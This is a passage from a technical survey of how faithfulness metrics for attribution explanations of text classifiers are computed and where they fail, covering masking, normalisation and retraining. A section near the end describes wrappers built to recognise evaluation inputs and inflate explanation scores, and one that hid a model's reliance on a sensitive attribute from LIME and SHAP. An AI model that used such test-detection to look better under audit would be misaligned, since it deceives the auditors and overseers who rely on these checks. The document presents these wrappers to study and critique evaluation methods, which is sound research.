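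LIME's comprehensiveness is only 0.01 because it gave negative scores to "Great", "movie", "a" and "great". ferret discards tokens with negative scores, so the test removed only "nap", "!" and "for", and the Positive score hardly depended on them. The sufficiency of 0.53 is more damaging to LIME. Keeping only those three tokens or fewer cut the probability of Positive by more than half on average, which is hard to reconcile with the negative scores, since they imply that the discarded words counted against Positive.

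In the last row, every score is negative, so there are no tokens to remove and comprehensiveness is 0. The sufficiency of 1.00 is presumably a default value for an empty rationale, because a measured fall from a probability of 0.92 could be at most 0.92.

### Related measures

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) measures performance over a whole dataset instead of the probability for one text. The study masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in every text in steps of 10%, highest scores first, and plotted the model's performance against the share masked. AUC-TP is the area under this threshold-performance curve. The printed formula uses the fall in performance, which would make a larger area better, but the paper's results treat the smallest area as best, as does EvalxNLP (Dhaini et al.). This fits a curve of performance itself,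 because the area under it is small if the model fails early.

AUC-TP is based on the assumption that removing the evidence for a prediction makes the model perform worse. This holds only for texts that the model originally classified correctly. If masking the two occurrences of "great" changed the nap sentence's prediction from Positive to Negative and so corrected an error, performance would rise, and the explanation would score worse for correctly identifying the cause of the error. AUC-TP also uses correct labels, contrary to Jacovi and Goldberg's rule for faithfulness tests.

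A similar measure comes from medicine. Ngai and Rudzicz (2022), in *Doctor XAvIer*, described a system that extracts symptoms from conversations between doctors and patients and then predicts a diagnosis. Their feature attribution dropping (FAD) curve plots accuracy against the percentage of features dropped, but only up to 20%. They summarise it as a normalised area, the N-AUC:

N-AUC = area under the curve from 0% to 20% / (20% × highest accuracy)

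A steep early fall gives a small area, so a smaller area is better. Integrated gradients had smaller areas than Shapley values on all seven diagnosis groups, with 0.48 against 0.77 for ADHD. The test covered only 81 cases, and the explained model took 549 patient and symptom features as input rather than the tokens of a text.

The 20% cut-off comes from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a fifth of causes produce four fifths of effects. Ngai and Rudzicz call the cut-off an estimate. If a model spreads its reliance over half the text, even a correct ranking will produce a shallow curve and a poor score. They also note that dropping a feature correlated with others can raise accuracy. The formula uses the highest accuracy reached on any of the compared methods' curves, so one method whose removals raise accuracy changes the scale for all of them.

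The FAD curve ranks features by absolute score, so it can remove words that other tests keep. In the nap sentence, LIME's largest score in absolute terms is −0.24, for the second "great". A FAD curve would remove that word first, whereas ferret's comprehensiveness never removes it. Even AUC-TP and N-AUC, which are built similarly, can disagree. In Dhaini and colleagues' results on film reviews, DeepLIFT had the best N-AUC of eight methods but the second-worst AUC-TP.

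The third column of the nap sentence's table compares the ranking of the attribution scores with the ranking of the leave-one-out scores, which come from removing one token at a time. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) used this comparison to test attention weights. The usual statistic is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

SHAP's τ of 0.43 means that 15 of the 21 pairs were in the same order and 6 were not. The 0.52 for integrated gradients means 16 and 5, so its apparent lead is a single pair. Its scores are all negative, but this doesn't affect τ, which depends only on their order.

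This correlation assumes that tokens contribute independently. Both occurrences of "great" in the invented function have leave-one-out scores of 0, so a method that credits them, as Shapley values do, will seem less faithful. Leave-one-out scores would get a perfect τ by construction. Crothers and colleagues worry that such tests may only validate one explanation against another.

### Why the scale depends on the model

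A perfectly correct explanation ought to get a perfect score whatever model it explains. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show with small examples that it doesn't. Their first two models are linear and have four features, each either present (1) or absent (0):

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With all four features present, both models output 1. Each feature contributes exactly its weight, so the weights are the correct attributions.

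To compute comprehensiveness, one removes the features in order from highest score to lowest. In f₁ the removals lower the output by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn, so the total falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 3.0 / 4 = 0.75. In f₂ the total falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90.

Edin and colleagues compute sufficiency by removing features from the lowest score up, leaving the top three, the top two, the top one and finally none. The falls are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 for f₁, averaging 0.50, and 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 for f₂, averaging 0.35. Both explanations are exactly right, but the explanation of f₁ looks worse on both measures only because f₁ relies on more features.

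Interactions between features matter as well. The other two models combine features with OR (∨), where one of a pair is enough, and AND (∧), where both are necessary:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ ∨ x₂) + 0.3(x₃ ∨ x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ ∧ x₂) + 0.3(x₃ ∧ x₄)

These models have no weights that can be read directly as correct attributions, so Edin and colleagues tried every order of removing tokens and kept the best scores. The table shows the drops in model output used to calculate those scores.

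| Model | Falls in the most damaging order | Best comprehensiveness | Falls in the least damaging order | Best sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| f₂ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |
| f₃ (OR) | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| f₄ (AND) | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |

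The first removal from a pair has no effect in the OR model, as with the two occurrences of "great", but eliminates the pair's whole contribution in the AND model. Because both measures average the same kind of fall, the best possible sufficiency score is also the worst possible comprehensiveness score. The worst explanation of the AND model therefore scores 0.65 on comprehensiveness, while the best explanation of the OR model scores only 0.60.

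Measures based on performance have their own scale problem. Atanasova and colleagues found that on e-SNLI a convolutional network had the best faithfulness scores for seven of nine explanation methods, and suggested that this was because of its simpler architecture. But before any tokens were removed, the network's F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for BERT. If a smaller area under the performance curve counts as better, the weaker model has an advantage from its lower starting score.

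### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues' remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

(The paper's equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but its algorithm matches the version above.) The correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ now both score 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

Finding the exact limits means comparing every possible order of removing the tokens, and a text of 12 tokens has about 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore approximate the limits with beam search, which builds orders one token at a time. At each step, it extends each of the B best partial orders with every remaining token, adds up the falls in output so far, and keeps the best B. They run one search for the largest total and another for the smallest. For N tokens, the number of model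 runs grows with B × N², whereas plain AOPC needs about N runs.

A beam of five was enough on most of the datasets Edin and colleagues tested. With that beam, the search on BERT took about a minute for a 100-token text on an A100 graphics processor, and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. Models trained on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, needed a beam of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that the output for those texts changes only when several tokens are removed together, and that a narrow search would miss these combinations.

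The experiments covered twelve classifiers, based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Normalisation changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods. On the five datasets of longer texts, Kendall's τ between the raw and normalised rankings of models ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 for comprehensiveness and from 0.43 to 1.0 for sufficiency. For rankings of attribution methods, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. For a given model and text, the limits are the same for every method, so rescaling cannot reorder the methods. Small changes in their ranking can appear only when scores are averaged over texts with different limits.

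The raw scores can therefore be used to choose between methods on a single model, which is how ferret and EvalxNLP use their measures, but they are not reliable for ranking models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared AOPC across models, and argue that those studies' conclusions may need to be re-examined.

Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, the best method, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues guess that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' simplifying assumptions less well. Another possible explanation is that the search exploits odd responses to heavily masked text, since the upper limit comes from whichever order lowers the output most, regardless of why.

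*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) had also warned that unnormalised areas are not comparable between models. Its reference point is an ideal explanation whose first removal brings performance down to the fully masked level. This reference is simpler to compute, but for some models no explanation can reach it. In f₁, for example, no single removal causes a drop of more than 0.4.

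### When masking scores rank models

Crothers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They masked tokens in order of their integrated-gradients scores until the predicted class changed, and defined fidelity as 1 minus the average share of tokens masked by that point. If the class never changed, the text received the maximum penalty. They applied this measure to BERT and RoBERTa models on four datasets.

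BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally good at classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. However, BERT's fidelity score was 30.4 out of 100, while RoBERTa's was 11.8. The gap arose because RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same on 86% of the comments no matter how many tokens were masked, compared with 9% for BERT.

This is weak evidence about the quality of the explanations. About 91% of the comments in the validation set were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment will rarely make it toxic, so it is sensible for a model to keep predicting "not toxic". Crothers and colleagues suggest that the model's low fidelity may reflect a useful robustness. They point out that masking one important word after another resembles an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to a text to flip the prediction. In a news item about a Venezuelan "recall vote",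 an attack that replaced "vote" with "election" changed the predicted topic from world news to business, and so did masking "vote".

Earlier work had found lower scores for RoBERTa than for BERT and proposed that RoBERTa might be less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how each model responds to masked text. They also trained 32 models on adversarial examples and found no consistent effect on faithfulness, although earlier small-scale experiments had linked such training to an increase. BERT's fidelity on one dataset of online comments rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack used in training, while on film reviews it stayed between 45 and 50.

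They propose calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking". They still consider the measure suitable for comparing explanations of the same model, but advise against using it to compare models, and recommend checking, for each dataset, whether removing words should change the label at all. Normalisation solves only part of the problem, because it corrects for the range of scores possible for a model, but that range still depends on how the model responds to mostly masked text.

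### Raw scores in a study of pruned language models

The practice has continued with larger models. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, studied pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it needs less compute to run. They took five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, removed up to 16 attention layers one at a time, and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for LIME and KernelSHAP on eight datasets. They conclude that pruning makes explanations less faithful, a trend they report in 67 of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and method.

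Pruning produces a different model, so the scale problem can affect this comparison. The study compares raw, unnormalised scores and does not cite *Normalized AOPC*, although Maria Maistro and Tuukka Ruotsalo co-wrote both papers. It justifies its choice of measures with a 2022 comparison in which those measures gave better scores to more faithful explanations. That supports using them to rank explanations, but not to rank models.

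Comprehensiveness usually fell as layers were removed, which suggests worse explanations, but sufficiency often fell too, which suggests better ones. For Mistral 7B on BoolQ, removing 16 layers lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.344 to −0.003 and its sufficiency from 0.145 to 0.053. For Qwen-3 8B on film-review sentences, comprehensiveness fell from 0.354 to 0.280 and sufficiency from 0.367 to 0.216. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that lower confidence may be part of the reason, since a probability that starts lower has less room to fall in either test. A change in how features interact could also lower both scores, as going from the AND model to the OR model does, even with the best possible explanations.

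In some results, comprehensiveness and sufficiency worsen or improve together. Removing one layer from Llama-3 8B lowered its comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 0.384 to 0.088 and raised its sufficiency from 0.127 to 0.349, while accuracy stayed at 0.82. After three more layers were removed, the scores were back near their original values, at 0.342 and 0.125. LIME's explanations may have become much worse and then recovered. But both scores also get worse from f₂ to f₁, even though the attributions are perfectly correct, so the model may instead have temporarily spread its reliance over more tokens. The raw scores are not enough to tell which happened.

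The claim that pruning harms faithfulness is therefore unproven rather than refuted. Normalising every score would take a great deal of computing time. Edin and colleagues report that the time grows in proportion to model size, which implies roughly an hour per 100-token text for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the pruning study covers 136,000 pairs of model version and text. Normalising the scores for a sample of short texts at two or three pruning levels would be feasible. Scoring random token orders on each pruned model, as DeYoung and colleagues did for their classifiers, would take even less time. If the random scores fell along with LIME's, much of the apparent loss of faithfulness would come from the model's response to missing tokens rather than from the explanations.

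## When the shortened text is unlike the training data

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and related measures all require running the classifier on texts with words missing. Suppose a classifier was trained on complete film reviews, and a tester removes the 20% of a review's words with the highest attribution scores. The probability of Positive falls from 0.92 to 0.50. The classifier may have relied on those words. But the shortened review may also be so unlike the training reviews (an out-of-distribution input) that the output is erratic, in which case removing a different 20% might have had much the same effect. The fall in probability doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

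*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be in images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet test images with a constant value cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new model trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original model couldn't use it.

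Text classifiers have the same weakness. When every token is masked, only the text's length remains, so a model should predict the most common class. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always predicting that class. Pretraining typically masks only 12% or 15% of tokens, and fine-tuning on complete texts may remove a model's ability to handle the mask token altogether.

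The errors can also favour one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when the researchers masked irrelevant parts of the image but left the tumour visible. They measure this "missingness bias" by comparing how often a model predicts each class on complete and reduced inputs. If a sentiment classifier leaned towards Negative on shortened texts, almost any explanation of a positive review would get a high comprehensiveness score, and even a good explanation of a negative review might get a low one.

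### The problem for a single trained model

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this usual objection incomplete. They concede that for one fixed model there is no doubt that removing the words caused the fall in its output. A model trained on shortened texts might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

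Their stronger objection is that these explanations can be "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect. People expect a token's score to reflect what the model learned from data to treat as evidence. But on unfamiliar inputs, the model's output, and therefore the score, also depends on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, meaning tendencies that come from its design and training settings.

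Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Replacing a word with the mask token to test its importance leaves the same input every time, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a Positive probability of 0.95, but one happens to give the lone mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90. The comprehensiveness of "superb" is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, even though both models learned the word equally well.

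The argument depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer whose classifier often receives truncated messages may care about how the model responds to shortened text, whatever the cause. But a score that varies with the seed in this way is a poor guide for someone who wants to know why the model called a complete review positive.

### Ways of removing a token

Some ways of removing tokens produce inputs that are closer to the training data than others. Hase and colleagues compared five of them on BERT and RoBERTa, using film-review sentences (SST-2) and sentence pairs (SNLI), with ten training runs per condition. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell. Because every method removed the same tokens, the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the inputs were.

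The table shows what the model receives when one removes the second "great" from "Great movie for a great nap!", along with the results.

| Method | What the model receives | Accuracy on shortened texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | A mask token in place of "great" | Among the best two |
| Attention mask | The whole sentence, but the other tokens take no information from "great" | Among the best two |
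| Deletion | "Great movie for a nap!" | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros in place of the embedding of "great" | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
| Averaging over substitutes | Many complete sentences, with words such as "quick" or "long" in the gap | Often more than 10 points below the best |

Deleting most of the words in a sentence rarely leaves an ordinary sentence, though deleting one word can. For models without special training, Hase and colleagues recommend replacing words with the mask token or hiding them with the attention mask. DeYoung and colleagues' original measures use deletion.

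The poor result for averaging is surprising, because the method is meant to avoid unnatural inputs. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* as a replacement for zero vectors. A language model suggests words for the gap, the classifier runs on each completed sentence, and the method averages the outputs, weighted by the probability of each completion. They used it to measure the effect of single tokens, but when 80% of a sentence is missing, the language model has to invent most of the content, and the invented words may support a different class. The low accuracy may therefore come from misleading content rather than unfamiliar inputs.

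Averaging can also hide a word's influence. Likely substitutes for the first "Great" in the nap sentence include "Good" and "Perfect", so the Positive probability may barely change even if the classifier relied on "Great".

A related approach rewrites the text so that it still reads naturally. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applies this to generative language models. Results were consistent across rewriting models but not across other ways of replacing tokens. According to the paper, natural inputs are especially important for models not fine-tuned on the task. The consistency is reassuring, but rewriting models trained on similar text could share the same errors.

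### Retraining on the shortened texts

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove the unfamiliarity by retraining. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute attribution scores for every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-scored share of each example, such as 10% or 50%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
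4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set, and compare it with that of models trained after random removal.

If accuracy falls further than with random removal, the scores identified useful information. On three image datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. The experiment took a lot of computation, with five training runs on each of 540 modified datasets.

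The main drawback is that the attributions explain the original model, not the retrained one. A test on artificial data by Hooker and colleagues shows why this matters. They created 16 features that all contained a shared noise term, but only four carried information about the label. They then removed the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that only ROAR had shown the ranking to be bad.

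But the other 12 features were useful to their linear model because they act as suppressor variables, which let it cancel out the shared noise. Removing them takes away information the original model relied on, so at least part of the quick fall is a correct result about that model. ROAR tests which features carry information about the label, but a model may also use features that don't. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their formal account of faithfulness tests because it changes the model.

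Redundant words can also make a faithful explanation appear to fail. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies on "great", a faithful explanation gives that word the top score. After "great" is masked, a new model can learn to use "liked", so accuracy stays high even though the explanation was faithful.

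Their solution, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the scores after each round of masking and retraining. The new model's explanation should point to "liked", which is masked in the next round. They summarise the results on a scale where 0% means no better than random masking and 100% means that performance falls at once to its fully masked level.

The results varied with both the model and the task. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa but −13.9% for an older recurrent network. For RoBERTa, it scored higher than plain gradients on long film reviews (35.1% against 25.4%) but lower on one synthetic question-answering task (−27.9% against 34.0%). Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and Madsen and colleagues found that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile.

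Retraining can also leak the label. Suppose the explanations mark "bad" as evidence in negative reviews, so the tester masks it there but leaves it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) applied Gaussian blurring to attribution maps for images. Blurring cannot add any information about the classifier, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because it makes the removed pixels cluster together. On one dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained model with 71% accuracy, but removing a single random block of the same size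 left it with 28%. Scattered gaps destroy little information because neighbouring pixels are highly redundant. The experiments didn't include text, where removing neighbouring words together could have a different effect.

### Training on masked texts in advance

An option that takes less compute is to include masked texts in the model's normal training, so that the model tested is the one that will be used. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Because the masks are random, training doesn't require computing explanations. The model has to learn which class is most likely given the remaining words, which is close to what a removal test is supposed to measure.

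This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on shortened texts improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the ways of removing tokens almost disappeared.

The explanation scores also often got worse. On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.52 for ordinary BERT models and 0.36 for those trained on masked copies. These are raw scores from different models, so the drop doesn't show that the explanations got worse. Hase and colleagues argue that the ordinary models' scores were better partly because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that pushes the probability to 0 or 1.

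*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* develops the idea further by masking tokens in half of each training batch, at random rates between 0% and 100%, and leaving the other half intact. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. The models now did about as well with every token masked as they would by always predicting the most common class.

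Even if a model is trained on randomly masked texts, the masks chosen by an attribution method may produce texts unlike its training data. Random masking rarely removes every sentiment word from a review while leaving the rest, but masks based on a good attribution may. The paper therefore checks each masked test set by comparing the model's internal vectors with those from randomly masked validation texts. Only models trained with masking passed consistently, with a few exceptions when every token was masked. Passing means only that the test found no evidence of a difference, so it doesn't prove that the masked texts resemble the training data.

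The most faithful methods on these models were leave-one-out and a search for the most damaging order of masking. Both use masking, so they have an advantage in a masking test. The approach also works only when users can choose how to train their model. The paper covers masked language models such as RoBERTa, not generative ones.

Researchers have also proposed remedies for models that are already trained, and each has its own cost:

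- Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model on random masks and then remove no more of the input during testing than during fine-tuning. One copy serves for all explanation methods, and the random masks leak no labels. In tests on images, time series and text, they deliberately degraded explanations by known amounts, and their measure recovered the correct ranking better than earlier ones. Ordinary removal scores sometimes placed random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. The drawback is that the tested copy is still not the original model.
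- Sridhar and colleagues leave the model untouched and correct its outputs. If z is the vector of class logits, they replace it with Wz + b, where W is a small matrix and b a vector. A two-class model needs only six numbers. They report less missingness bias on medical data, including questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B. But they choose W and b so that shortened inputs keep the class predicted for the complete input. Sufficiency rewards exactly that, so its improvement on brain scans is weak evidence of better explanations.
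- Soft masking hides parts of token vectors instead of whole tokens, which is meant to keep the input closer to the original.

### Making familiarity part of the definition

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from Guide Labs published in August, build this requirement into the definition of faithfulness. They define an attribution as faithful only relative to a particular model, a family of interventions, such as replacing tokens with the mask token, and a tolerance ξ. It must satisfy two conditions:

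- **Agreement:** The scores predict the effect of each intervention to within ξ. If Δ is the observed change in the output logit and Δ̂ the change predicted from the scores, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- **Validity:** The model's training included the kind of altered input that the interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the model for it.

Agreement depends heavily on the chosen interventions. In the invented function, each "great" has a leave-one-out score of 0, which exactly predicts the effect of removing either one alone. The sum of the scores predicts that removing both will also have no effect, but the output falls by 1.

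Most of the tests described so far do not meet the validity condition. An ordinary BERT classifier was not trained on texts with half their words deleted, so no attribution can be faithful to it with respect to such deletions, even if the scores predict the results well. Guide Labs' own model, Steerling-8B, meets the condition for masking because it was pretrained to reconstruct masked text. For classifiers already in use, Hase and colleagues' concession suggests the more modest claim that a removal test shows how the model responds to shortened texts, which leaves open how much the test reveals about complete texts.

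### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far the two can come apart. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) They placed a second BERT model, which they call a case detector, in front of an ordinary classifier. The detector learned to distinguish complete texts, texts reduced to their explanation, and texts with the explanation removed. For the last two, it also learned to identify the class that the explanation supported. The wrapper then works as follows:

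1. If the text is complete, it goes to the original classifier, whose output is returned unchanged.
2. If the text contains only the explanation for a class, the wrapper gives that class a probability of 1.
3. If the explanation for a class has been removed, the wrapper gives that class a probability of 0.

In one example, a classifier gives a complete review a Positive probability of 0.7. The probability falls to 0.4 when the words in the explanation are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper replaces the 0.4 with 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for that prediction.

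The table shows the results on film reviews, where each explanation consisted of the top 10% of tokens. The F1 score on complete reviews was 92.4 throughout, and the predictions and explanations for these reviews did not change.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
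| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random tokens scored higher with the wrapper than any real method did without it. Sufficiency improved much less, because the classifier was already confident when given only the explanation. The wrapper raised scores even though the detector was right on only 85% to 94% of the film-review inputs. On some other datasets, the detector occasionally misclassified complete texts as shortened ones, and the F1 score fell by up to about 1.5 points.

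Training the classifier on masked texts doesn't prevent this. A text missing a tenth of its words is still easy to tell from a complete one, so someone could put the same kind of detector in front of the classifier.

Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a test in which a separate evaluator model, trained on randomly masked texts, predicts the label from the explanation alone. They chose words typical of the predicted class in the training data, without checking which words the classifier had used. With ten such words per film review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on complete reviews. EVAL-X is meant to detect explanations that merely encode the predicted label, but it missed these by Hsia and colleagues' criterion of a 10% drop in accuracy.

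### Does gaming invalidate the scores of ordinary models?

Hsia and colleagues conclude that these measures are unsuitable as benchmarks, because work to improve a benchmark score should bring real progress. They contrast the measures with ImageNet, where reducing image classification errors required advances. Scores on these measures rose from 0.18 to 0.89 without any change in the explanations.

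This is a good argument against using the scores as a target, but it doesn't show that they are meaningless for a classifier that nobody has manipulated. The wrapper gets its high scores from a component built to recognise the test. An ordinary classifier has no such component, and in the table above, random tokens score well below all three methods for such a classifier, as we would expect if the scores measure something real.

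The experiment shows that two models can agree on every complete review and still differ by 0.71 in comprehensiveness for the same explanations. An ordinary classifier's responses to shortened texts can vary in the same way, though by chance rather than by design. Evaluators need to check how much these responses distort each model's scores, for example by repeating the test with another way of removing tokens and with models trained from other random seeds. If the ranking of attribution methods changes, the test is probably measuring the response to unfamiliar text at least as much as the quality of the explanations.

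A search over explanations can also optimise the scores without changing the model. Hase and colleagues tried a simple search that draws random sets of tokens, typically using 1,000 model runs, and keeps the set with the best score. On SNLI, it reached a sufficiency of −0.02 for ordinary BERT models, compared with 0.20 for LIME (lower is better). For models trained on masked copies, the same search reached only 0.15. Near-perfect sets were much easier to find when the shortened texts were unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues consider searching for the best-scoring explanation legitimate only for models trained on masked texts.

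The risk is greatest when a model's developer stands to gain from a good result. Hsia and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who used a similar wrapper to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute from LIME and SHAP. A random baseline may not expose such a wrapper. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each explanation method, and a detector tuned to one method might leave the scores for random tokens low. An auditor who can only query the model would therefore need other evidence, such as the code and weights, before trusting a high score.

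## Masking tokens partially instead of removing them

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat every token as either in the rationale or out of it, and use the attribution scores only to decide which. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed masking each token partially, in proportion to its score. They wanted to take the size of the scores into account and to avoid the unfamiliar inputs that result from removing whole words.

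In an invented example, attributions A and B score the words in "I like this movie". Both give "like" 0.9, but A gives "movie" 0.8 and B gives it 0.1. Both score "I" and "this" close to 0, in the same order. A and B select the same words at every rationale length, so their comprehensiveness and sufficiency are always equal. Yet under A, "like" and "movie" matter about equally, while under B the prediction depends almost entirely on "like". Zhao and Aletras use a similar example, but their two attributions rank the words differently, so averaging over rationale lengths could separate them.

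### How soft masking works

Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency take five steps:

1. Scale the attribution so that each token has a score aᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. For soft sufficiency, keep each element of token i's embedding with probability aᵢ, and otherwise set it to 0. For soft comprehensiveness, keep each element with probability 1 − aᵢ.
3. Run the model on the altered embeddings and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A rise counts as 0.
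4. Run the model on an input of all zeros and record that fall too. Call it D₀.
5. Compute the two scores:

soft comprehensiveness = fall with important tokens mostly masked / D₀

soft sufficiency = 1 − (fall with important tokens mostly kept / D₀)

Higher is better for both soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency. Suppose the probability is 0.92 for the full text and 0.42 for the all-zero input, so the difference, D₀, is 0.50. If the probability is 0.57 with the important tokens mostly masked, soft comprehensiveness is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If it is 0.82 with them mostly kept, soft sufficiency is 1 − 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.80.

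A and B now produce different inputs. Each embedding in BERT-base has 768 elements. The comprehensiveness test sets about 691 of them to zero for "like" under either attribution, but for "movie" it sets about 614 to zero under A and about 77 under B.

If the model gives the predicted class at least as high a probability for an all-zero input as for the text, D₀ is 0 and the scores are undefined. This could easily happen with a classifier that predicts "not toxic" by default.

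Zhao and Aletras argue that soft masking keeps the input closer to the training data, but they did not test this directly. An embedding with half its elements set to zero is not the embedding of any word. In the comprehensiveness test, a token with a score of 1 becomes a zero vector, and zero vectors did badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison of ways to remove tokens. Soft masking resembles dropout, a training technique that sets random elements to zero, so training may have exposed a model to similar inputs, although BERT's standard dropout rate is only 10%.

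### Diagnosticity

To show that the soft measures were an improvement, Zhao and Aletras needed a way to grade faithfulness measures. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, had proposed one, which they call diagnosticity. For a measure F and two explanations u and v of the same prediction, it is

D(F) = P(F rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

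Nobody knows which of two explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues built pairs in which they considered one explanation, u, "highly likely" to be more faithful than the other, v. They took u from a real attribution method, whose computation depends on the model, and used random numbers between 0 and 1 for v. They also proved that if this assumption is wrong with probability ε, the estimate of D is off by at most ε.

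They drew 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two models, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN). The real attributions came from LIME, leave-one-out, saliency and integrated gradients. The table shows how often the real attribution scored higher on each measure, averaged over the datasets.

| Measure | BERT | CNN | Average model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
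| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation between scores and the probability as tokens are added back | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between scores and the effect of removing each token | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top token changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

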